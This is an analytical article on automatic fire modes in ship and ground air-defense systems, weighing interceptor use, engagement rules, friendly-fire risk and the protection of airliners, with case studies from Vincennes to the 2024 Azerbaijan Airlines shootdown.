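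Drones are a weaker reason for automatic fire than missiles, because many of them are slow. A Shahed flies at roughly 50 meters a second. With the same radar horizon and 10 seconds per approval, a ship's crew would have about 460 seconds, enough for 46 approvals. Approving a shot at each of the 209 drones that the Emirates counted on the first day would have taken one officer about 35 minutes, and many crews shared that work over many hours. A single swarm of 200 would still be too many for one officer approving shots one by one. Approving fire on the whole swarm at once would take no longer than approving a shot at one drone, provided that no friendly aircraft was among them.

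That condition matters because drones are also the targets that crews most easily confuse with aircraft, as the officers in the Red Sea explained. A ballistic missile leaves a crew little time, but it is hard to mistake for anything else unless the system produces a false track. Crews need more time to identify drones, and they usually have it. The military case for automatic fire is therefore strongest against ballistic missiles and fast sea-skimming missiles, and much weaker against the slow drones that make up most of the targets.

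Automatic fire can also waste interceptors. A Ukrainian officer told The Times that he was "astonished" by reports of Gulf defenses firing as many as eight Patriot missiles at one target, sometimes a cheap drone. The Economist's *$6m fireworks* (2026) gives lower figures. Gulf commanders tended to fire at least two interceptors at each ballistic missile, and missile defenses stopped only an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the drones, while aircraft and cheaper weapons handled the others. The article calculates that the defenders had used between 1,900 and almost 3,000 interceptors by mid-March, based on the 887 missiles and 2,581 drones destroyed by then. In Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom*, Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the University of Oslo, assumed an average of 2.5 interceptors per ballistic missile.

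An attacker can use decoys to exhaust a battery that fires automatically. Suppose a battery has 32 interceptors and fires two at every object that meets its criteria, and the enemy sends 10 missiles mixed with 10 decoys. The battery runs out after 16 objects. If missiles and decoys arrive in random order, it will have engaged eight of the 10 missiles on average, leaving two unopposed. A crew that recognized half of the decoys could engage everything else with 30 interceptors. Even if it also mistook one real missile for a decoy, it would engage nine missiles, one more than the automatic mode's average. The crew has this advantage only if it has enough time and can tell missiles from decoys, and a good decoy fools people as well as computers.

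Ignat's complaint that the automatic mode uses too many missiles may also be partly about how commanders set it. Firing two or three interceptors at each target is a choice that a crew in semi-automatic mode can also make. The extra interceptors also stop more missiles. The Emirates reported that none of the first day's 137 ballistic missiles reached land, and a defense that fired one interceptor at each would probably have let some through.

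In *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, Laird (2026) argues instead that the waste arose because the coalition's batteries could not share their tracks in real time, so two of them would fire at the same missile. His remedy is IBCS, an Army network that combines data from many radars and assigns each target to the best-placed launcher. Laird is an advocate for this system, and he misreports the incident he opens with, writing that the American F-15s over Kuwait were not hit when all three were lost. But duplicated shots are a plausible source of waste, and changing each battery's mode would not stop them.

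A battery that wastes interceptors early in a war has fewer left for later. According to the Moshe Dayan Center, an Israeli research institute, the Gulf states had used some 80 percent of their PAC-3s after five weeks, while Iran still had significant numbers of missiles and drones. The shortage then spread to other regions. RUSI's *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are ‘beyond critical’* (2026) reports that by September 2026 American officials were using that phrase to describe their own Patriot stocks in Europe.

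## Can automatic fire be narrowed instead of switched off?

Commanders can narrow automatic fire on any system that lets them set detailed conditions for a shot. A well-chosen rule can exclude almost all civil aircraft and still cover low, fast missiles, which leave the crew the least time to react. It cannot reliably exclude a friendly jet that flies like a missile and fails to answer IFF, and the crew has to engage slow drones manually.

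### Drawing the envelope

A rule for automatic fire is a list of conditions, and the system fires only at a track that meets all of them. Each condition protects some traffic, but an attacker may also exploit it to avoid being fired on.

| Condition | What it spares | What it also lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Traffic over land or near an airport | A missile that turns and comes in from that side |
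| Range | Distant aircraft | Missiles the ship could have hit earlier, with time for a second shot |
| Height | Airliners at cruising height | Missiles that fly high and then dive |
| Speed | Helicopters, light aircraft, climbing airliners | Slow drones |
| Closest approach | Aircraft that will pass well clear | Missiles aimed at another ship |
| Target type | Everything outside the chosen class | Attackers that the system puts in the wrong class |
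| Identity | Aircraft that give a valid reply | An attacker that copies a valid reply |

The closest approach is how near a track would pass if it kept its present course. For a ship that is barely moving:

closest approach = distance × sine of the angle between the track's course and the line to the ship

An aircraft 20 kilometers away that is flying 5 degrees off a direct course toward the ship would pass 1.7 kilometers from it. At 10 degrees off, it would pass 3.5 kilometers away. Limiting automatic fire to aircraft expected to pass within 2 kilometers therefore excludes most traffic, but a small error in the measured course can put a distant aircraft on the wrong side of the limit. The limit does not protect an airliner whose route runs over the ship.

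### What Navy rules contain

Speaking at CSIS, Druggan did not list the parameters crews can set in Aegis weapons doctrine. The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, a separate combat system for aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, works similarly, and its engineers have published more detail. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives a sample rule for the Phalanx gun and the Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range interceptor.

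Under the sample rule, both weapons fire automatically at radar-detected air tracks labeled "unknown" that fly at 500 knots or more. The missile apparently also requires one invalid response to an encrypted IFF query, while the gun requires none. Decoys stay in semi-automatic mode. Operators assign each such rule to a sector around the ship.

The 500-knot minimum would have excluded Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying at about 380 knots, but it would not always exclude an airliner at cruising height, which can exceed 500 knots over the ground with a strong tailwind. The height and closest-approach fields are blank in the sample, but operators can fill them in. On a system like this, a commander could impose a fairly strict limit in a crisis by making a few entries, without new software.

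The rule also determines how certain the system must be that a track is real. The software gives each track a quality score:

quality = logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that kind

One type of radar on these ships produces a false track from a single detection about once every 24 hours, so a new track from that radar starts with a score of 1.38. Each further detection raises the score and each miss lowers it. Officers can choose a "normal" or a "sensitive" response, and the sensitive one fires at a lower score.

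The Navy tolerates fewer errors as the consequences grow. According to Prengaman and colleagues, it accepts a false recommendation to fire once in *x* hours, a false automatic burst from Phalanx once in 10*x* hours and a false automatic missile launch once in 100*x* hours. The value of *x* is secret. If it were 100 hours, a ship that left automatic missile fire on around the clock could expect a false launch about every 14 months, and a fleet of 20 such ships could expect one about every three weeks. Using the automatic mode for fewer hours therefore reduces the risk as well. These rates cover only objects that do not exist, so shots at real friendly aircraft would add to them.

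Public sources describe fewer settings for Phalanx: automatic mode, manual mode and an order to hold fire. The U.S. Navy lists high-speed aircraft as well as missiles among its automatic targets, so a friendly jet flying fast and low is the kind of object Phalanx was designed to hit. The current version has a camera, which could help a crew check what is approaching. Raytheon, the gun's maker, included "programmable & dynamic no-engage sectors" in a 2007 briefing, but the slides do not show whether the guns at sea have them.

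### One rule, four tracks

Suppose a ship is patrolling off a coast with a civil airport. Its crew loads a rule that permits automatic fire only if all five of these conditions hold:

- The track's speed is at least 230 meters a second, about 450 knots.
- Its height is below 300 meters.
- Its closest approach is within 2 kilometers.
- It has given no valid transponder reply, military or civil.
- It is in the seaward half of the compass.

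Four tracks then approach, all heading straight for the ship.

| Track | Speed | Height | Valid reply | Sector | Result | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing airliner | 190 m/s | 3,000 m | Yes | Landward | Spared | Right |
| Sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s | 5 m | No | Seaward | Shot | Right |
| One-way attack drone | 50 m/s | 100 m | No | Seaward | Spared | Wrong, but a person has time to fix it |
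| Friendly jet with a dead transponder | 240 m/s | 150 m | No | Seaward | Shot | Wrong |

The airliner fails four of the five conditions, so the rule would prevent automatic fire on it even if its transponder broke or it approached from the sea. The rule also does not depend on what the crew believes, so a mistake like the one on *Vincennes*, where the crew thought a climbing airliner was diving, would not change the result.

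The rule misses the hostile drone because the drone is slow. For the ship in the earlier time budget, a drone flying at an altitude of 100 meters comes over the horizon about 58 kilometers away. It takes about 19 minutes to arrive, which is enough time for a crew to study it and approve a shot by hand. If the crew lowered the minimum speed to include the drone, the automatic mode could also fire at helicopters and light aircraft without working transponders.

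The friendly jet is the serious failure because it meets every condition for automatic fire. A minimum speed of 280 meters a second would exclude it, but would also exclude any missile that flies at 270. A lower ceiling of 50 meters would exclude most returning jets, since few pilots return that low, and would still cover the missile, which flies at 5 meters. But a radar with an error of half a degree in its upward angle would mismeasure height by about 220 meters at a distance of 25 kilometers and by about 44 meters at 5 kilometers, so it could not apply this ceiling until the missile was close.

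It may be easier to change how the jets fly. If pilots return above 1,000 meters, the original ceiling keeps automatic fire from engaging them even when their transponders fail. It would also have protected the Tornado in 2003, which was at about 18,000 feet (5,500 meters). Returning high helps less around an aircraft carrier, where jets have to descend toward ships to land.

The effects of the conditions multiply. Suppose friendly aircraft make 2,000 flights near the ship, 1 percent have a dead transponder, and 5 percent of those come in low, fast and straight from the sea. The expected number of mistaken shots is 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one. Halving the transponder failures reduces it to 0.5, and also adopting a return procedure that cuts the 5 percent to 1 percent reduces it to 0.1. The real figure could be higher because the conditions are not fully independent. For example, battle damage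 that kills a jet's transponder may also force the pilot to fly home low and by the shortest route.

### Automatic fire against ballistic missiles only

Several intermediate designs use a simpler limit than a full set of conditions. The most familiar allows automatic fire only at ballistic missiles. This suits Patriot because the crew does not have to adjust a long list of parameters. Ballistic missiles also arrive faster and more steeply than any airliner.

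*Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, goes further and argues that people can usefully take part in these decisions only by overriding the computer. This claim is too strong for a single missile, since American captains in the Red Sea have made such decisions in 9 to 15 seconds, but it is more convincing for a barrage.

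The limit fails when the system falsely detects a ballistic missile, as it did over Karbala in 2003. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of earlier close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, when the automatic mode had trouble classifying and identifying tracks.

A second sensor could catch many false tracks if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Suppose each of two radars produces a false missile track in one hour out of 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so in the same hour only about once in a million hours. If the same interference affects both, that can happen as often as once in 1,000 hours. A different kind of sensor, such as a satellite that detects the heat of a launch, would therefore be a better check than another radar. A battery that lost its link to that sensor would have to return to human approval or accept a greater risk of firing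 at a false track.

### A countdown with a veto

A system could instead announce that it will fire after a set delay unless someone stops it. The defense would still work if the crew froze, took cover or died. The delay would also guarantee people some time to intervene, which the ordinary automatic mode does not.

The countdowns for several missiles can run at once. With the time budget's eight missiles at 900 meters a second, a 10-second countdown leaves about 4 seconds for launching. That is enough to fire at five of them, the same number as a single approval for the whole group would allow. But an officer who needs 10 seconds to check a track can check only one of the eight before the countdown ends. If one of the other seven tracks is a friendly jet, the system will probably fire at it.

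Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures the danger of an automated system partly by how much damage it could do before a person corrects it. He compares a veto at high speed to handing an inattentive passenger the steering wheel in dense highway traffic, which he calls "merely the illusion of control". He was more confident about Patriot and Aegis in an interview with Army AL&T, an Army magazine, saying their crews could take back control immediately. He was contrasting these systems with robots that hunt targets unsupervised, and the contrast is fair. But on *Gettysburg*, almost five minutes passed without the supervising officer ordering a halt.

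A veto is also harder to use after a long quiet watch. Hawley points out that people who have been monitoring a machine are slow to notice a problem and slow to take over. A countdown works best when the missile is slow enough to allow a long countdown, but in those cases the crew could usually have approved the shot anyway.

The system could calculate the last moment at which it could launch an interceptor in time, and end the countdown then. For a single subsonic missile, that could give the crew about a minute. Waiting that long would leave the ship no time for a second shot if the first missed.

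### One approval for a whole raid

Raid-level approval saves most of the time that separate approvals for each track take, and unlike a countdown, it doesn't lead to a shot if nobody decides. It also relies on a judgment that people may be well placed to make. An officer may not be able to identify each of 20 tracks, but can often tell that an attack has begun, particularly after a warning from another ship.

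The weakness is that a group can include a track that does not belong in it. If each track in a raid has a 1 percent chance of being friendly, a group of eight has about an 8 percent chance of containing at least one friendly aircraft, and a group of 40 has a 33 percent chance. Friendly and hostile tracks are especially likely to mix when fighters are chasing the attackers or returning from a strike through the same airspace, as on the night *Gettysburg* fired.

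Much depends on what the officer approves. Approval to fire on "everything from the north" would include any friendly jet that appears there a minute later. A fixed list of tracks would be safer, with the approval expiring after, say, 60 seconds. New tracks would then need a new decision, and the system would drop any track that slowed down, turned away or gave a valid reply. An enemy could exploit this by sending many small waves, each requiring a new approval. Against fast missiles, the crew might do better to approve a narrow sector for a short time, as long as it knew where its own aircraft were.

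### A ring around the ship

Another design permits automatic fire only at targets within a few kilometers and requires a person to approve each shot beyond that range. This protects distant airliners from automatic fire, whatever their speed or identity, and reserves it for when waiting is least useful. Few innocent pilots fly low and fast toward a warship at such close range.

A ring works best as a backup for a crew that has already shot down part of the raid. In the time budget, a crew approving each shot could engage six of eight missiles flying at 300 meters a second. If a Phalanx opens fire at 2 kilometers and needs 3 seconds for each missile, it would have just enough time for the remaining two. The last would be about 200 meters away when the gun finished with it, close enough for fragments to hit the ship. Against missiles flying at 900 meters a second, the crew could engage only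 one, and the gun would have about 2 seconds for the other seven.

Relying on the ring alone also gives up the layers outside it. Prengaman and colleagues calculate the chance of stopping a whole raid in two steps:

chance of stopping one missile = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^number of attempts

chance of stopping the raid = (chance of stopping one missile)^number of missiles

If each attempt to intercept a missile succeeds 70 percent of the time, three attempts stop a given missile 97.3 percent of the time, and the ship stops all four missiles in a raid about 90 percent of the time. With one attempt at each missile, it stops all four only 24 percent of the time. Limiting automatic fire to an inner ring weakens the defense only a little if the crew can still use the outer layers by hand, but a lot if the missiles are too fast for that.

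The ring also works poorly for carriers and the ships beside them, because friendly jets and helicopters routinely fly close by. *Gettysburg* fired at friendly jets that were returning to land on their carrier.

### Where filters fail

Filters that narrow automatic fire rely on tracks, which can be wrong. Druggan pointed out that an aircraft has already moved by the time a radar screen shows its position. The system has to allow for errors in the ship's own position, the radar beam and the target's predicted path, so narrow limits need better measurements. If a system confuses two crossing tracks, it can label a missile as an aircraft, or an aircraft as a missile.

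Weather can also create false tracks. During trials of the Ship Self-Defense System in 1997, a layer of air trapped radar waves near the sea surface, and echoes from several hundred miles away appeared close to the ship. The system reduced the problem by responding more slowly where false echoes were common and by using Doppler measurements of how fast an object was moving toward the radar. It still engaged target drones automatically. The trials are good evidence that software can reject false echoes, but they did not test whether it can recognize a friendly jet without a transponder.

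Filtering by target type has become harder. CSIS's *The Enduring Role of Fires on the Modern Battlefield* argues that cheaper guidance and propulsion have blurred the distinctions between airplanes, helicopters, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles. People call Iran's Shahed a drone, a loitering munition or a remotely piloted aircraft, although it does the job of a missile. It flies at about the speed of a small propeller plane, so a rule that exempts light aircraft by speed and height will usually exempt Shaheds too.

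An enemy who learns the rule can also imitate whatever it exempts. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking", meaning that the attacker exploits a system's predictable behavior without breaking into its software. Some exemptions are harder to exploit this way than others. A missile that climbs to 3,000 meters to get above the ceiling comes into view about 240 kilometers away, which gives the crew more than 13 minutes of warning if it flies at 300 meters a second. A civil transponder reply is much easier to imitate, because civil codes have no encryption. A rule that exempts aircraft by height is therefore safer than one that exempts any aircraft with a civil code. If a suspicious track gives a valid civil reply, the system should perhaps refer it to a person instead of clearing it.

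Commanders can make imitation harder by keeping the limits secret and changing them. If every ship uses the same rule, an attacker who finds a gap in one ship's defenses has found it in all of them. But frequent changes are also dangerous, because crews have to know which rule is active. In 2003, a tactical director made a mistake even though the settings were simpler.

### Better identification as an alternative

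If the main problem is a friendly jet whose transponder isn't working, better identification might allow commanders to restrict automatic fire less. Improvements to IFF help in some cases. American forces have replaced the code used in the 2001 sample rule with Mode 5, which is harder for an enemy to copy. But a more secure code doesn't help an aircraft whose transponder has no power, which was probably the Tornado's problem. It also couldn't have helped *Gettysburg* if the ship failed to match replies with tracks. That failure happened in 2024, so the newest equipment had not solved the problem by then.

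Networks that share sensor data address a different part of the problem. If radars follow a jet continuously from takeoff, it can keep the label "friend" even after its transponder fails. That is the best argument for IBCS, the Army's sensor-sharing network. In June 2026 Laird wrote that IBCS had an exceptional record in flight tests that connected it with Patriot, the F-35 and several radars. He also noted that Poland had fielded it and that the United States had chosen it to help defend Guam.

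Laird, an advocate for IBCS, does not report how many tests, misses or wrong identifications there were. Successful intercepts would show that the network can guide a missile with another unit's data, but not how often it mislabels friendly aircraft in crowded skies. His article treats IBCS as absent from the Gulf fighting, so the war did not test it either.

He also claims that IBCS would probably have prevented the friendly-fire incident over Kuwait. But AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* also suggests that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down the jets. If so, a network of ground radars and launchers would have helped only if someone had passed its information to the pilot in time.

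Sharing data can also introduce errors. Prengaman and colleagues warn that connecting several sensors can produce extra tracks of one object when the systems do not work well together. A network can also spread a wrong label to every unit. A unit that depends on the network is worse off when the link fails, as Link 16 did on the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown.

Machine-learning classifiers, which learn to recognize targets from examples, are another possibility. Druggan said in about 2021 that the missile defense side of Aegis already used AI to analyze archived ground-test data and improve the algorithms that pick out warheads. Engineers can check the results of that work before a ship depends on them. He also wanted software to draw the crew's attention to useful clues. For example, two aircraft flying in close formation away from an airport are probably military, as is an aircraft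 that turns very sharply.

Lieutenant General Gainey's more ambitious plan, for software that identifies the threat and selects the weapon, was still a goal in August 2025. Defense One also reports that the technology company Anduril won a $200 million contract in March 2025 to make MADIS, a Marine Corps drone defense, more autonomous. The contract shows that there is demand for more autonomy, but it doesn't show how accurate the system would be.

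Scharre cites a 2015 study in which image classifiers were more than 99.6 percent confident that patterns resembling static were animals or other objects. Classifiers have improved a great deal since then. But real attacks and damaged friendly jets are rare, so an air defense program has few examples of the cases that matter most, and its confidence in those cases may be unreliable.

Militaries could test these systems without firing anything. Prengaman and colleagues describe running the Ship Self-Defense System at a shore site and counting the false decisions it would have acted on. The same method would work for a new classifier or a narrower rule. To be about 95 percent confident that the system makes fewer than one error per 10,000 hours, testers would need roughly 30,000 hours without an error. One installation would take more than three years to collect those hours, but 30 installations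 could do it in six weeks. Ordinary traffic would not include enough hard cases, so some of the hours should come from large exercises in which friendly pilots fly home low with their transponders off.

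## How can airliners be protected near active air defenses?

A government can protect airliners by restricting air defense weapons, or by keeping civil aircraft out of range and making any that remain easier to identify. Closing the airspace early is safer than restricting the weapons, because it works whether a person or a computer makes a mistake. But governments often close airspace late or only in part. An airliner's safety then depends on how the defenders identify it and what they are allowed to shoot at.

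### Corridors, notices and radio calls

In 1988, the Gulf had air corridors, a published warning, transponder codes and an emergency radio frequency, but the USS *Vincennes* still shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

A corridor is a lane of airspace that aviation authorities mark on charts. Flight 655 was in one called Amber 59, which was 20 nautical miles wide for most of its length over water. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, 18 such routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters. In one week that July, at least 1,775 airline flights passed through the area that Oman's controllers handled, or about one every six minutes.

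With corridors over half the sea, an aircraft's presence in one is weak evidence that it is an airliner:

odds that a track in a corridor is an airliner = earlier odds × (share of airliners in corridors ÷ share of attackers in corridors)

If every airliner keeps to the corridors and attackers fly at random, half of the attackers will also be in a corridor, so finding a track in one only doubles the odds that it is an airliner. If attackers choose corridors on purpose, those odds do not change. Admiral Crowe thought an attacker probably would choose one to confuse its target. Iraqi jets already followed the airways on their way to attack ships, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along them. Corridors are more useful for ruling out airliners, since a track outside all of them is probably not an airliner.

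The captain of *Vincennes* thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centerline of its corridor, because he had seen airliners keep to the centerline. The corridor extended ten miles to each side, so the aircraft was still inside it. The pilot had no way of knowing that the captain expected him to fly more precisely than the rules required.

The published warning was a notice to airmen (NOTAM), a short message that aviation authorities send to airlines and pilots. In its notice of September 1987, the United States told aircraft in the Gulf to listen on 121.5 megahertz, the civil emergency frequency, and warned that failing to answer a ship could put them at risk. It could only warn them, because it did not control the airspace and could not close it. Crowe complained that few airlines changed their routes. Rerouting would have used more fuel on every flight,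 and with warships moving around the whole Gulf, it was not obvious which route was safer.

Radio warnings also depended on a busy pilot hearing them. Investigators thought that Flight 655's captain was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, because he was climbing and talking to two sets of Iranian controllers. Five of the nine warnings in the investigation's summary went out on a military distress frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, only one warning, sent by *Sides* about 40 seconds before the launch, was unmistakably meant for him. *Sides* also aimed its missile radar at the aircraft, which usually made Iranian fighters turn around, but airliners don't carry equipment to detect it.

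Obeying a warship could also endanger an airliner. On 8 June 1988, the frigate *Halyburton* challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. British Airways Flight 147 answered, turned as the ship directed and nearly hit another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested, and the American embassy apologized. American ships had too few civil-band radios to listen for emergency calls and talk to controllers at the same time. A direct line between the ship and the controllers would have been safer than giving orders to pilots.

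Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, wanted warnings to include the aircraft's transponder code, position, height, course and speed, so that a pilot could recognize his own flight. General Crist rejected the new wording because he considered a recently revised warning adequate. Fogarty also wanted airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, and to descend over land on the other side. A ship's crew would be unlikely to consider an aircraft at that height a threat.

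Fogarty's height rule suited long flights better than short ones. Flight 655's route was only 123 miles long, and its assigned height was 14,000 feet. It was climbing at about 1,900 feet a minute and covering five or six nautical miles a minute, so it would have needed 13 minutes and more than 70 miles to reach 25,000 feet. To follow the rule, it would have had to circle over Iran before leaving the coast and again over the Emirates before landing.

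Flight 655's transponder code could have identified it if the ship had known which flight the code belonged to. Controllers assign each civil flight a four-digit code using the digits 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 combinations. Flight 655 sent 6760 throughout. But American ships had little current information about which codes airlines used, and the only timetable they had received was five days old. It listed the flight's departure as 9:50, but the aircraft took off 27 minutes late.

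Most airliners now also broadcast their identity and satellite position over a system called ADS-B, which anyone with an inexpensive receiver can read. This is a big improvement on a timetable, but it fails when someone jams satellite navigation, as defenders often do to stop drones.

### Three airliners shot down since 2014

The three best-known shootdowns of airliners since 2014 involved ground-based missiles. None of the official findings establishes that an air defense system fired automatically.

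| | Malaysia Airlines 17 | Ukraine International 752 | Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and place | 17 July 2014, eastern Ukraine | 8 January 2020, Tehran | 25 December 2024, near Grozny, Russia |
| Deaths | 298 | 176 | 38 of 67 aboard |
| Weapon | Buk | Tor-M1 | Pantsir-S, according to preliminary findings |
| Who decided to fire | A crew that investigators have not publicly identified | The unit's operator, without permission | Not officially established |
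| Automatic mode | No finding that it played a part | No, a person fired | Possible, but unconfirmed |
| Airspace | Closed only below 32,000 feet | Open | Closed after the first hit |

A Buk missile exploded near the cockpit of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 as it flew from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur (Euromaidan Press, *ICAO acknowledges Russia’s responsibility for shooting down flight MH17*, 2025). The aircraft broke up over territory held by pro-Russian separatists. A Buk launcher has its own radar and can engage targets without the separate search radar and command post that would give its crew a wider view of the traffic. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of helping to bring the launcher into position, and thought it likely that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft.

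Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and Flight 17 was flying at 33,000. Such a limit can protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, but a Buk can reach far higher. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the crash, concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace completely. Three days before the crash, a Ukrainian military transport was shot down at a height that suggested a weapon more powerful than a shoulder-fired missile. About 160 airliners still crossed eastern Ukraine on the day of the crash before controllers closed the area.

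The shootdown in Tehran came about four hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, when Iranian air defenses were expecting a counterattack. According to the March 2021 final report by Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew of a Tor-M1 unit had moved it and failed to realign it properly, so its directions were wrong by more than 100 degrees. As a result, an airliner climbing away from Tehran's main airport appeared to be approaching from another direction.

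The operator tried to report the track to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. The rules did not allow him to fire without the center's permission, but he fired anyway, and fired a second missile about half a minute later. The approval rule failed because he could fire from the console without approval.

Iran had not closed its airspace, but its military had asked controllers to get military clearance before each departure. That should have told the coordination center which aircraft were about to appear, but it didn't help a unit that couldn't reach the center. The danger was apparent even outside Iran, and the U.S. aviation regulator had barred U.S. airlines from Iranian airspace about two and a half hours before the shootdown. Canada's forensic team, which reported in June 2021, found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but blamed its authorities for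 leaving the airspace open.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

The Azerbaijani case is the one in which an automatic mode might have mattered. The Embraer jet was flying from Baku to Grozny on a foggy morning while Russia was defending the area against Ukrainian drones. According to Fortune (2024), President Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijani President Ilham Aliyev that the air defenses were repelling drones as the airliner tried to land.

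Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash* quotes Kazakhstan's preliminary report at length. The cockpit recorder picked up an impact at 05:13:31 UTC and another 25 seconds later. The aircraft was climbing through about 3,500 feet, and neither of its satellite navigation receivers had a signal. The pilots thought they had hit birds. They lost their hydraulics but stayed in the air for another 74 minutes, crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan.

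Putin gave a fuller account in October 2025, in the Kremlin's *Meeting with President of Azerbaijan Ilham Aliyev* (2025). He said that Russia had been tracking three drones that night and that its air defenses had "technical malfunctions." He emphasized that the two missiles had not hit the aircraft directly, and said they had exploded perhaps ten meters away, possibly because they self-destructed.

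That last point means little, because anti-aircraft missiles commonly explode near a target and spray it with fragments. Two missiles that had lost their targets are also unlikely to have destroyed themselves beside the same airliner 25 seconds apart. Both were more likely guided toward the airliner or something very close to it.

In April 2026, Azerbaijan and Russia issued a *Joint Statement* (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) that attributed the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system". That phrase could mean that the system fired automatically at a wrong target, that the equipment was faulty, or that the crew made a mistake that diplomats chose to describe gently. In July 2025, the Azerbaijani news site Minval had published an unauthenticated statement in which the Pantsir's commander supposedly said he fired on orders he received by telephone. If the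 statement is genuine, people made the decision to fire.

The technical inquiry hasn't settled the question. Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* identifies the weapon as a Pantsir-S, a Russian system with short-range missiles and guns, but only from preliminary findings. According to the Russian news agency TASS, Kazakhstan's transport ministry said in December 2025 that warhead fragments had presumably damaged the aircraft and that it could not determine where they came from. Putin had blamed fragments of the missiles rather than their warheads. Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026) reported that the inquiry was still open on 1 May 2026. The inquiry includes a working group on the risks of flying over or near conflict zones, according to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency.

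Russia's aviation agency said that the airspace had been closed because of the drones, but Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ-190AR 4K-AZ65, Wednesday 25 December 2024* notes that the agency did not say when. In the controllers' recordings, a regional controller in Rostov told colleagues that "Carpet", the code word for an order to clear civil aircraft from the area, applied around Grozny from minute 15. This was apparently 05:15, about 90 seconds after the first hit. He called Grozny about the order at 05:21:42. The news agency Turan reports that the closure was ordered eight minutes after the hit, which matches the time of that call rather than the start of the closure.

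The order was too late on either reading. It would have been too late even if it had come several minutes earlier:

time to clear the area = time to pass on the order + distance to the edge ÷ aircraft speed

The order took almost seven minutes to reach Grozny, unless the tower had already heard by another route. The closed area had a radius of 50, presumably in kilometers, so an airliner at its center flying at 250 knots (7.7 kilometers a minute) would need another six and a half minutes to leave. The order would therefore have had to go out about 13 minutes before the first missile exploded, at around 05:00, to clear the sky in time.

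Russia probably had that much warning. Grozny is some 900 kilometers from the Ukrainian lines, a flight of about five hours for a propeller drone at 180 kilometers an hour. The airliner had left Baku only 78 minutes before it was hit. Turan makes a similar argument and considers the delay a possible sign of negligence. Aliyev complained that Russia closed the airspace only after the aircraft came under fire, although another Azerbaijani flight had received a warning ten days earlier, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025).

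### What the law requires

Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight." Governments adopted it in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and it came into force in 1998. The article also preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defense, so a state could still argue, for example, that it had to shoot down a hijacked airliner heading for a city.

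The Flight 17 case suggests that an honest mistake is a weak legal defense. In May 2025 the governing council of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, agreed that Australia's and the Netherlands' claims against Russia under Article 3 bis were well founded. Two months later the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible, although it thought the crew had most likely believed the target was a military aircraft. In September Russia appealed the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice and called the evidence fabricated, according to Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible* (2025).

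The Tehran case has moved more slowly. In March 2025 ICAO's council rejected Iran's objection that the council lacked jurisdiction over a complaint by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the next month.

Article 3 bis doesn't distinguish between a shot that a person approved and one that a system fired by itself, so a government that leaves a battery in automatic mode would presumably be just as responsible for what the battery hits. The article doesn't specify when governments should close their airspace. ICAO covers that in its standards for air traffic services and in two manuals.

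The older manual, which ICAO first published in 1990, covers military activities that could endanger civil aircraft. Under its guidance, the armed forces involved in a conflict should start the coordination with civil authorities. The state that manages the airspace must then identify the danger area and decide whether airliners should avoid it or may use it under certain conditions. If the military does not cooperate, that state has to decide with whatever information it has. This is reasonable, but the government making the decision may have the strongest reasons not to disclose the danger.

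The newer manual, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers risk assessment for flights over or near conflict zones. Under its guidance, states and airlines should judge for themselves how likely an attack or a mistake is and how bad the result would be. They should consider which missiles are in the area, how well trained the crews are, whether someone is controlling them, and how well civil and military authorities coordinate. An airline that applied this approach in January 2020 could have decided not to fly out of Tehran, without waiting for Iran to act. But few airlines can find out how a foreign battery identifies its targets, and almost none could learn which mode it is in.

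### Why governments close late

The most obvious reason governments leave airspace open is money. Closing it ends the fees airlines pay to use it, strands passengers and can stop a hub airport's business. Suppose closing for one night costs $5 million, and a shootdown would cost the equivalent of $1 billion in lives, compensation and other damage. Judged by average costs alone, closing is worthwhile only when the chance of a shootdown that night exceeds 1 in 200. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, a government that closes its airspace for 100 nights spends $500 million to avoid an average loss of about $100 million. But if it leaves the airspace open on all 100 nights, the chance of a shootdown is about 10 percent.

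So a government that keeps allowing flights through a long, low-level conflict may not be careless. But it needs to recognize the few hours when the danger is much higher, as it was around Iran's air defenses on 8 January 2020. The calculation also assumes that the government counts every life equally. Most of the people on Flight 17 were Dutch, but it was Ukraine that decided to keep the airspace open.

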